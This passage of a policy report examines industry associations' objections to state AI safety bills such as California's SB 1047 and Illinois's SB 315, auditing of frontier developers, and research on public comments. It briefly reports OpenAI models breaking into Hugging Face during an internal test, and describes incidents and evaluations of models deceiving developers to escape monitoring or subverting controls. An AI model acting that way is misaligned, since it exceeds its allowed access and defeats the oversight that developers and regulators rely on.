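According to Chamber of Progress, the coalition complained of "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope". Coverage was one of the clearer parts of the bill. A model was covered if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it and spent more than $100 million on that computing. A company that adapted another developer's covered model became responsible for the new version only if it spent more than $10 million on the additional training. A startup that built an app on such a model had no duties as its developer. The coalition's best evidence was that a state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the agency could not have removed the $100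 million minimum.

The definition of harm was less clear. The bill did not set a number for "mass casualties", and it included other "grave harms" of comparable severity. The coalition quoted the passage on weapons and "mass casualties", but its objection was that such harms were theoretical.

In the more important dispute, over liability, SIIA and CTA wrote that developers would have to "anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". The final bill required developers only to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk that their models would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Most misuse, including fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking, fell well below that threshold. The bill also excluded harm from information that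 people could easily find elsewhere.

Reasonable care does not guarantee success, either. To judge it, a court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan and how it compared with those of similar companies. Their letter also stated that the bill assumed developers could "assure the safety" of their models. That better describes earlier drafts, which required "reasonable assurance". Lawmakers changed the standard to reasonable care in August.

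Supporters who would not have to comply with the bill disputed the idea that it was harsh. Earlier that month, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that it did not even make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning liable whether or not they were at fault.

Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told Y Combinator and a16z in July that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. That summary did not exactly match the final bill, which also let the attorney general seek penalties for a violation that caused a smaller injury or created an imminent threat to public safety. Developers were therefore right to expect that the state might act before a disaster.

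The hardest dispute was over open models, which anyone can download and modify. SIIA and CTA claimed that the bill "would effectively prohibit developers from releasing adaptable AI models". The bill contained no such ban. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies under their own control, so they did not have to recall copies that others had already downloaded.

The developer of an open model did face a bigger legal risk than a company that kept its model on its own servers. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care about versions modified for less than that amount. If tests showed that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, its developer might not have been able to release it openly and still claim to have taken reasonable care. Open release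 would have remained possible for a model without such abilities. SIIA and CTA identified a real obstacle to releasing the most dangerous open models, but they overstated it by describing it as a ban on adaptable ones.

Earlier that summer, the investment firms Y Combinator and a16z promoted the exaggerated claim that developers could go to jail. The draft at that time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so, as Wiener replied, an honest misjudgment of a model's risks would not have been a crime. Lawmakers removed the perjury provision in August. The jail claim did not come from either association letter. SIIA and CTA did not mention jail in theirs, and neither did the passage that Chamber of Progress published from its coalition's letter.

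NetChoice later made a simpler mistake about SB 1047. In October 2025, Hedger told the White House that "state AI laws explicitly reference" a federal risk framework, and quoted a law firm's article that listed SB 1047 among those laws. Newsom had vetoed the bill 13 months earlier, shortly after the article came out.

The filings describe the bills partly correctly. The associations usually quoted real provisions, and some of their objections were precise. But CCIA quoted a superseded draft to Hochul, its coalition left out the condition in AB 1064, and SIIA and CTA described a duty of reasonable care as a duty to prevent every misuse. Each error made the rule look stricter than it was. A governor's staff should check such a letter against the final text before relying on it.

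### Should the developer or the misuser answer for the harm?

SB 1047 is the best test of the wrong-target argument because it would have held developers responsible for some harm that other people did. If a terrorist had used a covered model to make a weapon, the developer could have owed penalties for carelessly releasing a model that gave material help.

SIIA and CTA objected to putting the burden on "well-intentioned developers — not bad actors themselves", and CCIA made much the same complaint after the veto. The associations were wrong to present this as a choice between holding developers liable and holding bad actors liable. The bill did not remove anybody else's liability, and a terrorist who used a model to kill people would still have faced murder charges. CCIA's worry about unforeseen uses was also overstated, because a use that a careful developer could not have foreseen would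 rarely show a lack of reasonable care.

American law already works this way in other areas. A landlord who ignores broken locks can owe damages to a tenant attacked by a burglar, because the landlord could have prevented a foreseeable crime at a reasonable cost. The better version of the industry's argument is that an AI developer is in a worse position to prevent harm than the landlord. It may have millions of users with mostly innocent purposes, it cannot easily tell which of them are lying, and it cannot see what they do with an open model after release. These difficulties are a serious reason to limit a developer's liability, especially for open models, but a reasonable-care standard already takes them into account.

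The argument also depends on someone having misused the AI. Stout asked policymakers to distinguish harm from malicious people using AI from harm caused by a system's own behavior, and accepted that the two may occur together. SB 1047 covered both, including serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in 2026, no outside criminal had told them to. The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for an accident of that kind.

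California changed its approach in SB 53, which the table compares with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who sets the standard | Ultimately a court | Mostly the developer |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, if the developer reports its assessment and keeps to its own framework |
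| Harm that a user does with the model | The developer may owe penalties if it was careless | No penalty for the harm itself |
| Scale of harm | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

SB 53 penalizes a developer for its own conduct, namely failing to publish or follow a framework, failing to report an incident, or making false statements about risk. It is also easier to apply because it replaces "mass casualties" with a number, but it imposes a weaker duty in exchange for that clarity.

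NetChoice objected that New York's RAISE Act would punish developers for other people's actions. The objection had some basis in the version legislators passed in June 2025, because that version banned the release of dangerous models, but it does not apply to the amended law.

The wrong-target argument is *partly borne out*. It is right about something SB 1047 would have done, and it is a reasonable objection to broad liability for open models. It does not show that regulating developers lets misusers escape, and it is a weak objection to SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, which do not hold developers liable for what their users do.

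## Is it too early for binding safety rules?

In June 2026, NetChoice and CCIA both objected to the timing of Illinois's SB 315, telling Governor JB Pritzker that the state was ordering yearly audits of AI developers before anyone could carry them out. They could not easily use the wrong-target argument, because the bill does not hold developers liable for what their users do.

By then the legislature had voted. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House approved it unchanged, 110 to 0, six days later. Illinois legislators can override a veto with three-fifths of each chamber, so a veto would probably have failed if they had held to their votes. They did move fast. The Senate adopted four amendments on the day it passed the bill, the last of which the bill's sponsor had filed that day. Dougherty reported that Pritzker signed the bill on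 July 6, complaining that Congress and the president should have passed something similar.

### What the auditor has to check

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer, from January 1, 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

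The bill requires the auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority. Bos, writing for NetChoice, was therefore wrong to tell Pritzker that the bill set "no standards for what audits should assess".

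She was right that the bill prescribes no method. The auditor chooses one and describes it in the report. The bill does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is American accountants' term for their rules on auditing financial statements. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI safety. Accountants do have general standards for checking whether a company's controls work as claimed, which they use for SOC 2 reports on data security. An auditor could start from those, but they would not help in judging a test for biological weapons knowledge.

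DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out a weakness that neither association raised. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

### The same sentences in two letters

Bos wrote to Pritzker on June 2, and CCIA wrote three days later. Their descriptions of the auditing profession are nearly identical.

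| Subject | NetChoice, June 2 | CCIA, June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | "no credible or standardized ecosystem exists" | "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" |
| Credentials | "no broadly recognized certification standards, no licensing structures" | "no broadly recognized certification standards, licensing structures" |
| Supervision | "no established oversight mechanisms" | "or established oversight mechanisms" |

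The two letters' sentences about auditors also end with the same eleven words. The groups probably worked from a shared draft, which is common when associations oppose the same bill, so a governor's staff should count the letters as one assessment of the auditing market. Neither association cited a survey of the firms that might do the audits.

The two groups drew different conclusions from the shared passage. Bos argued that compliance was impossible, because developers would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or pay a fine. CCIA warned that audits might become "process for process's sake", with inconsistent results and little benefit to the public. CCIA's worry is more plausible, because a developer can almost certainly find someone to sign a report by 2028, but the report may not be very useful.

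Bos also mentioned penalties of up to $3 million, but that maximum applies only to repeat violations. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that failed to get its first audit would owe up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the duty covers. Only the attorney general can sue, and would have little reason to pursue a company that had searched for an auditor and found none.

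### Does the bill go further, hit startups and drive developers away?

Bos called it "misleading" to describe SB 315 as aligned with the laws of California and New York, since it "goes materially further". She was right about audits. Five law firms, including Latham & Watkins and Cooley (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), compared the statutes and found no audit duty in either of the earlier laws. Dougherty, however, reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large, which does not match the firms' reading. DLA Piper adds that where California and New York differ, Illinois generally took the stricter version.

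NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York's RAISE Act originally included a similar audit requirement, which disappeared during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. So Bos could call Illinois the outlier partly because the industry had helped remove that requirement from New York's law.

The rest of SB 315 adds little for a developer that already complies elsewhere. Latham & Watkins told clients that the law would require no significant new spending for more than a year. The sponsors described most of the bill fairly, though Bos's description was fair for the section she wanted the governor to strike.

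Her claim about startups was much weaker, because the audit duty exempts companies below the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which it can put in the model card that developers normally publish anyway. It must also report critical safety incidents.

A fast-growing developer has a better complaint. The law's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and must have an auditor by about April 1. Ninety days is a short time to find a qualified firm, negotiate access to secret material and set up security rules. But the company would know its revenue was approaching the threshold, and Latham & Watkins advises developers to watch their growth for this reason.

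Bos also predicted that frontier development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions" and that Illinois would lose jobs, but she did not name any company that trains frontier models in the state. She assumed that developers in Illinois would bear costs that their competitors elsewhere would not. But SB 315, like SB 1047, also covers developers elsewhere that deploy their models in the state, so a developer that moved would still be covered unless it stopped serving Illinois. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

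Nobody can yet measure whether investors will avoid the state, because the law does not take effect until January 2027. But the reason Bos gave for expecting companies to leave does not fit how the law works.

### Who could do the audits?

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column published after the signing, argued that the law requires an audit but "describes a profession that does not exist". This was also the associations' central point, though the column did not share their stake in the outcome.

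A few organizations were already doing related work when the associations wrote their letters. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. In May, METR (2026) also published a review of the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's risk report.

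So expert outsiders existed, and the largest developers were giving them access, but the companies set the terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post, a condition under which a financial auditor would not count as independent.

Latham & Watkins describes the auditor shortage more precisely than the associations did. Accounting and compliance firms may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers. But the law requires only that an auditor have "experience employing or contracting with" technical experts, so an accounting firm could qualify fairly easily by hiring a few specialists. The market would also be small, since only a handful of companies train models of this size and earn that much.

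Access for outside evaluators widened quickly in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. By October 15, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team's size at six. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories decided beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

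OpenAI announced narrower arrangements a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception.

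Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics thought the company had fallen well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but thought Goodfire's part resembled contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

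An SB 315 auditor would have a different job from any of these evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Auditor under SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the outsider is there | Anthropic agreed to it | OpenAI agreed to it | State law requires it |
| Question | How risky are the company's models and practices? | Do models try to subvert control, and would anyone notice? | Did the developer do what section 10 requires? |
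| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and staff | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information | Developer must publish the report, with redactions it explains |

The Illinois audit covers the easiest of these questions, which makes it practical by 2028. But some developers commit to so little in their published frameworks that an auditor would have nothing to test. *Show Your Work* gives the example of a developer that says it "may also solicit external expert input", which it could satisfy without consulting anyone.

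An auditor's independence could be harder to ensure than its expertise. The law bars financial ties between a developer and its auditor, but its list of definitions does not include "financial interest". A lawyer could reasonably ask whether Anthropic's partnership with Accenture would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic. The developer also picks and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the findings, but a firm that wants the same work next year still has a reason to be lenient.

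### Standards for auditors

The companies that now admit outside evaluators agree with the associations that standards are lacking. Anthropic wrote in September that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI told NPR much the same in November. Both companies had supported SB 315, so neither had an interest in making the bill's audit requirement look premature.

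Work on standards has started. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which outsiders then try to confirm or disprove. The proposal borrows from auditing in other high-risk industries, and Apollo calls it a minimal starting point. In Congress, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, and the FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed assessors. None of these efforts has produced a standard that an Illinois auditor could apply today.

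CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, and praised Connecticut's SB 5 for that step alone. Virginia was doing such a study under a law called SB 384, covering whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what technical standards are available, and whether a state agency could license and supervise verification organizations. But these organizations would judge AI systems against standards meant to prevent injury and property damage, which is much harder than checking a company against its own plan, as the Illinois audit would. A finding that nobody can yet certify a model as safe would not show that nobody can do the Illinois audit.

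Supporters of SB 315 think its audit requirement will create a profession of auditors. *Show Your Work* calls the law a "much-needed catalyst" for expertise and standards, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 date leaves about a year and a half to build them. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. The 2022 law required independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission then adopted detailed rules for those audits in October 2023. Illinois has not clearly assigned any agency to write such rules, though *Show Your Work* suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance.

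The new access that evaluators won in the autumn was probably due more to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Hugging Face break-in than to SB 315, whose duty was still more than a year away. Anthropic linked its decision to the accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and to a September essay by its chief executive. These voluntary programs may still train the people Illinois will need.

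The date also gives the state time to correct a mistake. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which would show where the law's wording causes trouble. If no usable standard exists by late 2027, the legislature can postpone the duty, as it can with any law that has not taken effect. Companies would have prepared for a rule that changed, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than Bos described.

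The evidence partly supports the argument that binding rules come too early. The associations said in June that there were no standards or licenses for frontier auditors, which was true then and was still true in early December. They were wrong to say that the auditors' work had no defined subject, and they have not shown that developers will be unable to comply in 2028. Their argument is stronger against a law like SB 1047, which would have had courts decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable, because experts still disagree about how to measure that risk.

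### Is existing law enough?

In their letters on frontier bills, the associations did not argue that existing law already covers the harms, but lawsuits against AI companies show why that argument is persuasive for other harms.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits and says it has built strong protections for young users. States have long sued companies for misleading customers about whether a product is safe, so the attorneys general did not have to wait for a chatbot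 law before suing.

The associations can fairly cite these suits. They can also argue that the prospect of having to pay for harm gives developers a reason to prevent it. A state that wins can impose continuing duties. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 settlement with Facebook required the company to have outsiders assess its privacy program every two years for twenty years.

But Facebook took on that duty only after the government accused it of deceiving its users. A lawsuit requires a past wrong and binds only the company that committed it. The Character Technologies case was settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and other developers learned little about what the law requires of them. The suits against OpenAI may take years.

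Illinois's SB 315 requires several things that no ordinary lawsuit could obtain in advance. Consumer protection law punishes false safety claims, but it doesn't generally make a company publish a safety plan, and a developer that says nothing about catastrophic risk deceives nobody. SB 315 makes large developers publish a plan and explain any material change to it within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which have no customers who could complain about them.

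The law also covers events that injure no one. One kind of "critical safety incident" is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Probably no one outside the company would know about it, and without a duty to report, a state could learn of it only if the company or an employee chose to speak. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that the aim was to have safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

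SB 315 has gaps of its own. The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone or cause a billion dollars in damage, so it might count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Hugging Face could probably have sued over the intrusion under laws that are decades old, so existing law may have offered more in this case than SB 315 would have.

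New AI rules also overlap with existing law. SB 315 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which consumer protection law may already forbid when a company makes them to its customers. NetChoice complained to Connecticut that a second law on the same conduct protects nobody further. That argument has some merit for the SB 315 provision and more for discrimination in hiring or lending, where the older statutes apply whether or not an employer or lender used software. Even there, a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, and a duty to tell applicants would make the older law easier to use.

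The existing-law argument is *partly borne out*. Existing law already covers much of the harm that chatbots and automated decisions cause, and states are using it. But it usually applies after someone has been hurt, and it does little to make developers disclose dangers before then. That is a serious limit when the harm could be catastrophic.

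## Do comments inform or sway federal agencies?

A federal agency proposing a binding rule has to answer serious objections, whereas Illinois's governor could sign SB 315 without answering NetChoice or CCIA. An association's evidence should therefore count for more in a public comment than in a veto request letter. Researchers have measured what associations cite in their comments on AI, and earlier researchers studied whether comments of any kind change rules.

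### What associations cite

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, for dockets about AI. A docket is the public file on one proposal or request for information. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, and together they had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and removed mass mailings, which left 2,664.

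A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited by link, footnote or reference list. In a test on comments that people had marked up by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted about 26,500 citations into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, and more than half were websites.

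Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length when comparing commenters. The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the number in a company's comment.

| Commenter | All sources | Research | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
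| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.6 (no clear difference) | 1.2 (no clear difference) |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Associations cite more sources in their comments than the companies they represent, but the study found no reliable difference between their total and those of civil society groups or universities. Their lead over companies is greatest in legal sources, followed by government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while associations make the legal case.

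Associations did not cite more research than companies did, which fits poorly with the associations' "too early" argument that governments should wait for better evidence. Tran and colleagues think companies' thin citations similarly conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

The category covers associations and coalitions from every industry that commented on AI, so the figures may not apply to CCIA or NetChoice. The researchers used software to classify organizations by industry, and it assigned the correct code to 84 of 100 in a test.

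Only 1.6% of the research that associations cited was their own (7 of 443 works), compared with 15.6% for companies and 40.3% for universities. This seems to favor the associations, but the percentage counts only research works, such as journal articles and preprints, and associations publish few of those. A report on an association's own website would usually be classified as a website. When the researchers included websites, associations were about as likely as companies to cite themselves at least once, and six of the 38 heaviest self-citers were associations or coalitions. The measure also ignores membership, so if NetChoice cited a paper by OpenAI, one of its members, that would not count as self-citation.

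### Why a citation count does not measure accuracy

A citation shows only that a commenter pointed to a source, not that the source is right, that it supports the commenter's claim, or that the claim matters to the rule. NetChoice was quoting a law firm's article when it cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an existing state law, so a count of citations would probably credit it with a source for the mistake. The US Chamber's figure of 713,000 lost jobs also came from a real report, which the Chamber had misread.

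A comment without citations can also be accurate and useful. TechNet did not need a research article to point out that a driverless truck cannot set out warning devices. A developer that explains how long a safety test takes may be the agency's only source for that information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, and a company can supply both from its own records.

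Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources. They also could not measure the effect on regulators, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation.

Studies of other industries have come closer to testing quality. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) compared comments on federal tobacco rules and found, according to Tran and colleagues, that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) studied the food industry's submissions to international health consultations and found that industry commenters cited their own evidence more often than others did. Tran and colleagues expected the same of AI companies but did not find it.

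These studies judge where evidence comes from but not whether it is true. An accuracy study of comments on AI would sample claims and check each source to see whether the commenter reports it accurately and whether it concerns the rule in question. Checkers should not know who wrote a comment, since knowing might make them read its sources less generously. Checking 2,664 comments this way would be slow, but checking a few hundred claims would be manageable.

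### Whose concerns the AI Action Plan reflected

The White House's 2025 request for views on its AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, the largest set of comments on American AI policy that researchers have examined. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all of them by type of organization and by outlook, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate", and read 45 closely.

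The researchers' sorting makes it hard to see what the associations wanted. They instructed the model to put every trade association under "civil society", together with individuals, universities, charities and companies outside the technology industry, such as PepsiCo. After the model discarded 485 responses as off-topic or too vague, 9,318 of the remaining 9,583 fell into that group. More than 9,000 responses came from individuals, so the group's results mostly reflect their views rather than the associations'. The researchers tried a second model, which agreed on the type of organization about 99% of the time. This shows that the rule was easy to follow, but not that it was suitable for studying lobbying.

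The close reading is more useful here because it treats six industry associations as a separate group. Three of them, BSA, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber, are among the eight that appear most often in AI disputes. Carvão and colleagues found that the associations generally supported federal preemption, voluntary frameworks and public spending on infrastructure. BSA, for example, asked for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard". The associations tended to share the views of established technology companies and were less hostile to regulation than the venture capital firms. Six hand-picked associations can't represent all those that responded, but the researchers also had the model tag trade groups separately and published the data, so someone else could study them all.

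Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the topics in the responses with those in the finished plan. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' worries about how AI would affect their lives were less visible. Their method detects shared subjects, so it doesn't establish whether the associations got what they wanted. A plan can discuss a subject at length and still reject what commenters wanted done about it.

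The plan could also resemble the industry's comments even if they had no influence on it. In January 2025, before the White House asked for comments, President Trump signed an order committing the government to "global AI dominance". If the White House already agreed with the industry, it would have written a similar plan even if no company had replied.

An analysis by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, supports this caution. The IAPP compared the plan with the 755 comments from organizations and found that the plan adopted common requests on AI education, energy and data centers. But the plan gave priority to the issue of "woke AI", which few organizations had mentioned, and left out copyright, a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, which many had raised. Nearly all of the individual commenters had written about copyright.

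Preemption is a case where credit is hard to assign. The plan directed the White House budget office to work with agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain funds. The IAPP listed this among the ideas that came mainly from the administration, while Carvão and colleagues found that industry commenters widely wanted federal law to override state rules. Both can be right, because the administration had backed a proposal in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws before it published the plan.

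The number of comments associations submit is also a poor guide to their influence. In 2024, the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are published for anyone to download. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found that 241 of the 326 comments came from individuals and only nine from business or trade associations. They concluded that officials did not appear responsive to the comments. If so, individuals gained little by submitting far more comments than associations did.

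### Whether comments change rules

Most evidence on binding rules comes from subjects other than AI. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) then examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew with the business share of comments.

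More recent work gives less support to the idea that commenters get their way. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Alexander Love (2026) tracked changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the study, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

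Being named in the explanation of a final rule therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a trade association has won anything. But a third of the citations did come with a change, so Love's figure does not show that comments are useless. An association may also comment to keep a provision it likes, and if it succeeds, the text stays the same.

Changes to a rule are also weak evidence of influence, because agencies revise their proposals for many reasons. Even at the Treasury Department, whose proposals are fairly stable, only about 57% of proposed obligations appear in recognizable form in the final rules, according to an analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

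Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to separate the effect of comments from the revisions the agency would have made anyway. They broke EPA rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched each comment to the obligations it discussed. Across 29 rulemakings, the EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But within any one rulemaking, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that some rules attract both more comments and more revision. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

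Fan and Yao found that obligations someone opposed were no more likely to change than those someone supported. Where organizations dominated the discussion, the changes were more often to wording than to substance. This last result is the least certain, because Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization had written it. They also chose rules that had attracted a lot of attention, all from one agency.

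Whether an agency changes a rule seems to depend on the kind of comment it receives. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter asked only for clearer wording, but less often when the request was substantive. They answered legal objections in the most detail yet rarely changed the policy because of them.

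That finding matters for the associations because they cite legal sources 3.3 times as often as companies do. If legal objections rarely change a rule, an association that raises them may be writing for a judge. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organized interests submitted massive comments that appeared aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. The vagueness argument has a better chance with the agency if the association asks for a definition instead of asking the agency to drop the rule.

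Studies that compare a proposal with the final rule miss any influence that came earlier. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. A company that persuades an agency before the proposal comes out can simply express support in its comment.

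Lobbyists can also go to OIRA, the White House office that reviews major rules. Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when interest groups lobbied OIRA more, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*. Business lobbyists, who usually wanted weaker protections, had the advantage. This is a correlation, and groups may lobby hardest on rules that officials already expect to change.

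The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a rule without public comment for "good cause", a term it does not define (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found in *Access Denied* that six science agencies skipped public comment for 182 of the roughly 600 final rules they issued in the first half of 2025. An association with good access to officials loses less from a skipped comment period than a member of the public, for whom a comment may be the only way to be heard.

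### How California cut back its rule on automated decisions

California's privacy agency is a useful AI case because it published successive drafts of a binding rule and had to answer the objections to each. It is a state agency, so the case shows how comments can work under a stricter duty to reply than federal agencies have.

The rule gave consumers rights when a business used software to help decide matters such as loans, housing and jobs. In November 2024, the agency's board advanced a broad draft. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the draft covered software that merely "substantially facilitated" a human decision, and it applied to important decisions, extensive profiling and the training of such software.

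Companies and their organizations submitted 90% of the comments on the early drafts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025). In February 2025, CalChamber (2025) objected that the draft exceeded the agency's legal authority, intruded on the work of the legislature and governor, and conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions.

In April, the board narrowed the rule's key definitions and dropped limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). In May it approved the weaker version for a last round of comments, and in July it adopted that version largely unchanged.

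| | November 2024 draft | Rule adopted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes a decision, replaces human judgment or substantially facilitates it | Replaces or substantially replaces human judgment |
| When consumers can opt out | Important decisions, extensive profiling and training | Important decisions |
| Definition of "artificial intelligence" | Included | Deleted |
| Estimated first-year cost to business | $834 million | $143 million |

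The agency's staff produced the cost estimates, according to Carrier Management (2025), and the lower one is for the May version. Rinehart's ten-year calculation started from the higher estimate, so it applies to a draft that California did not adopt.

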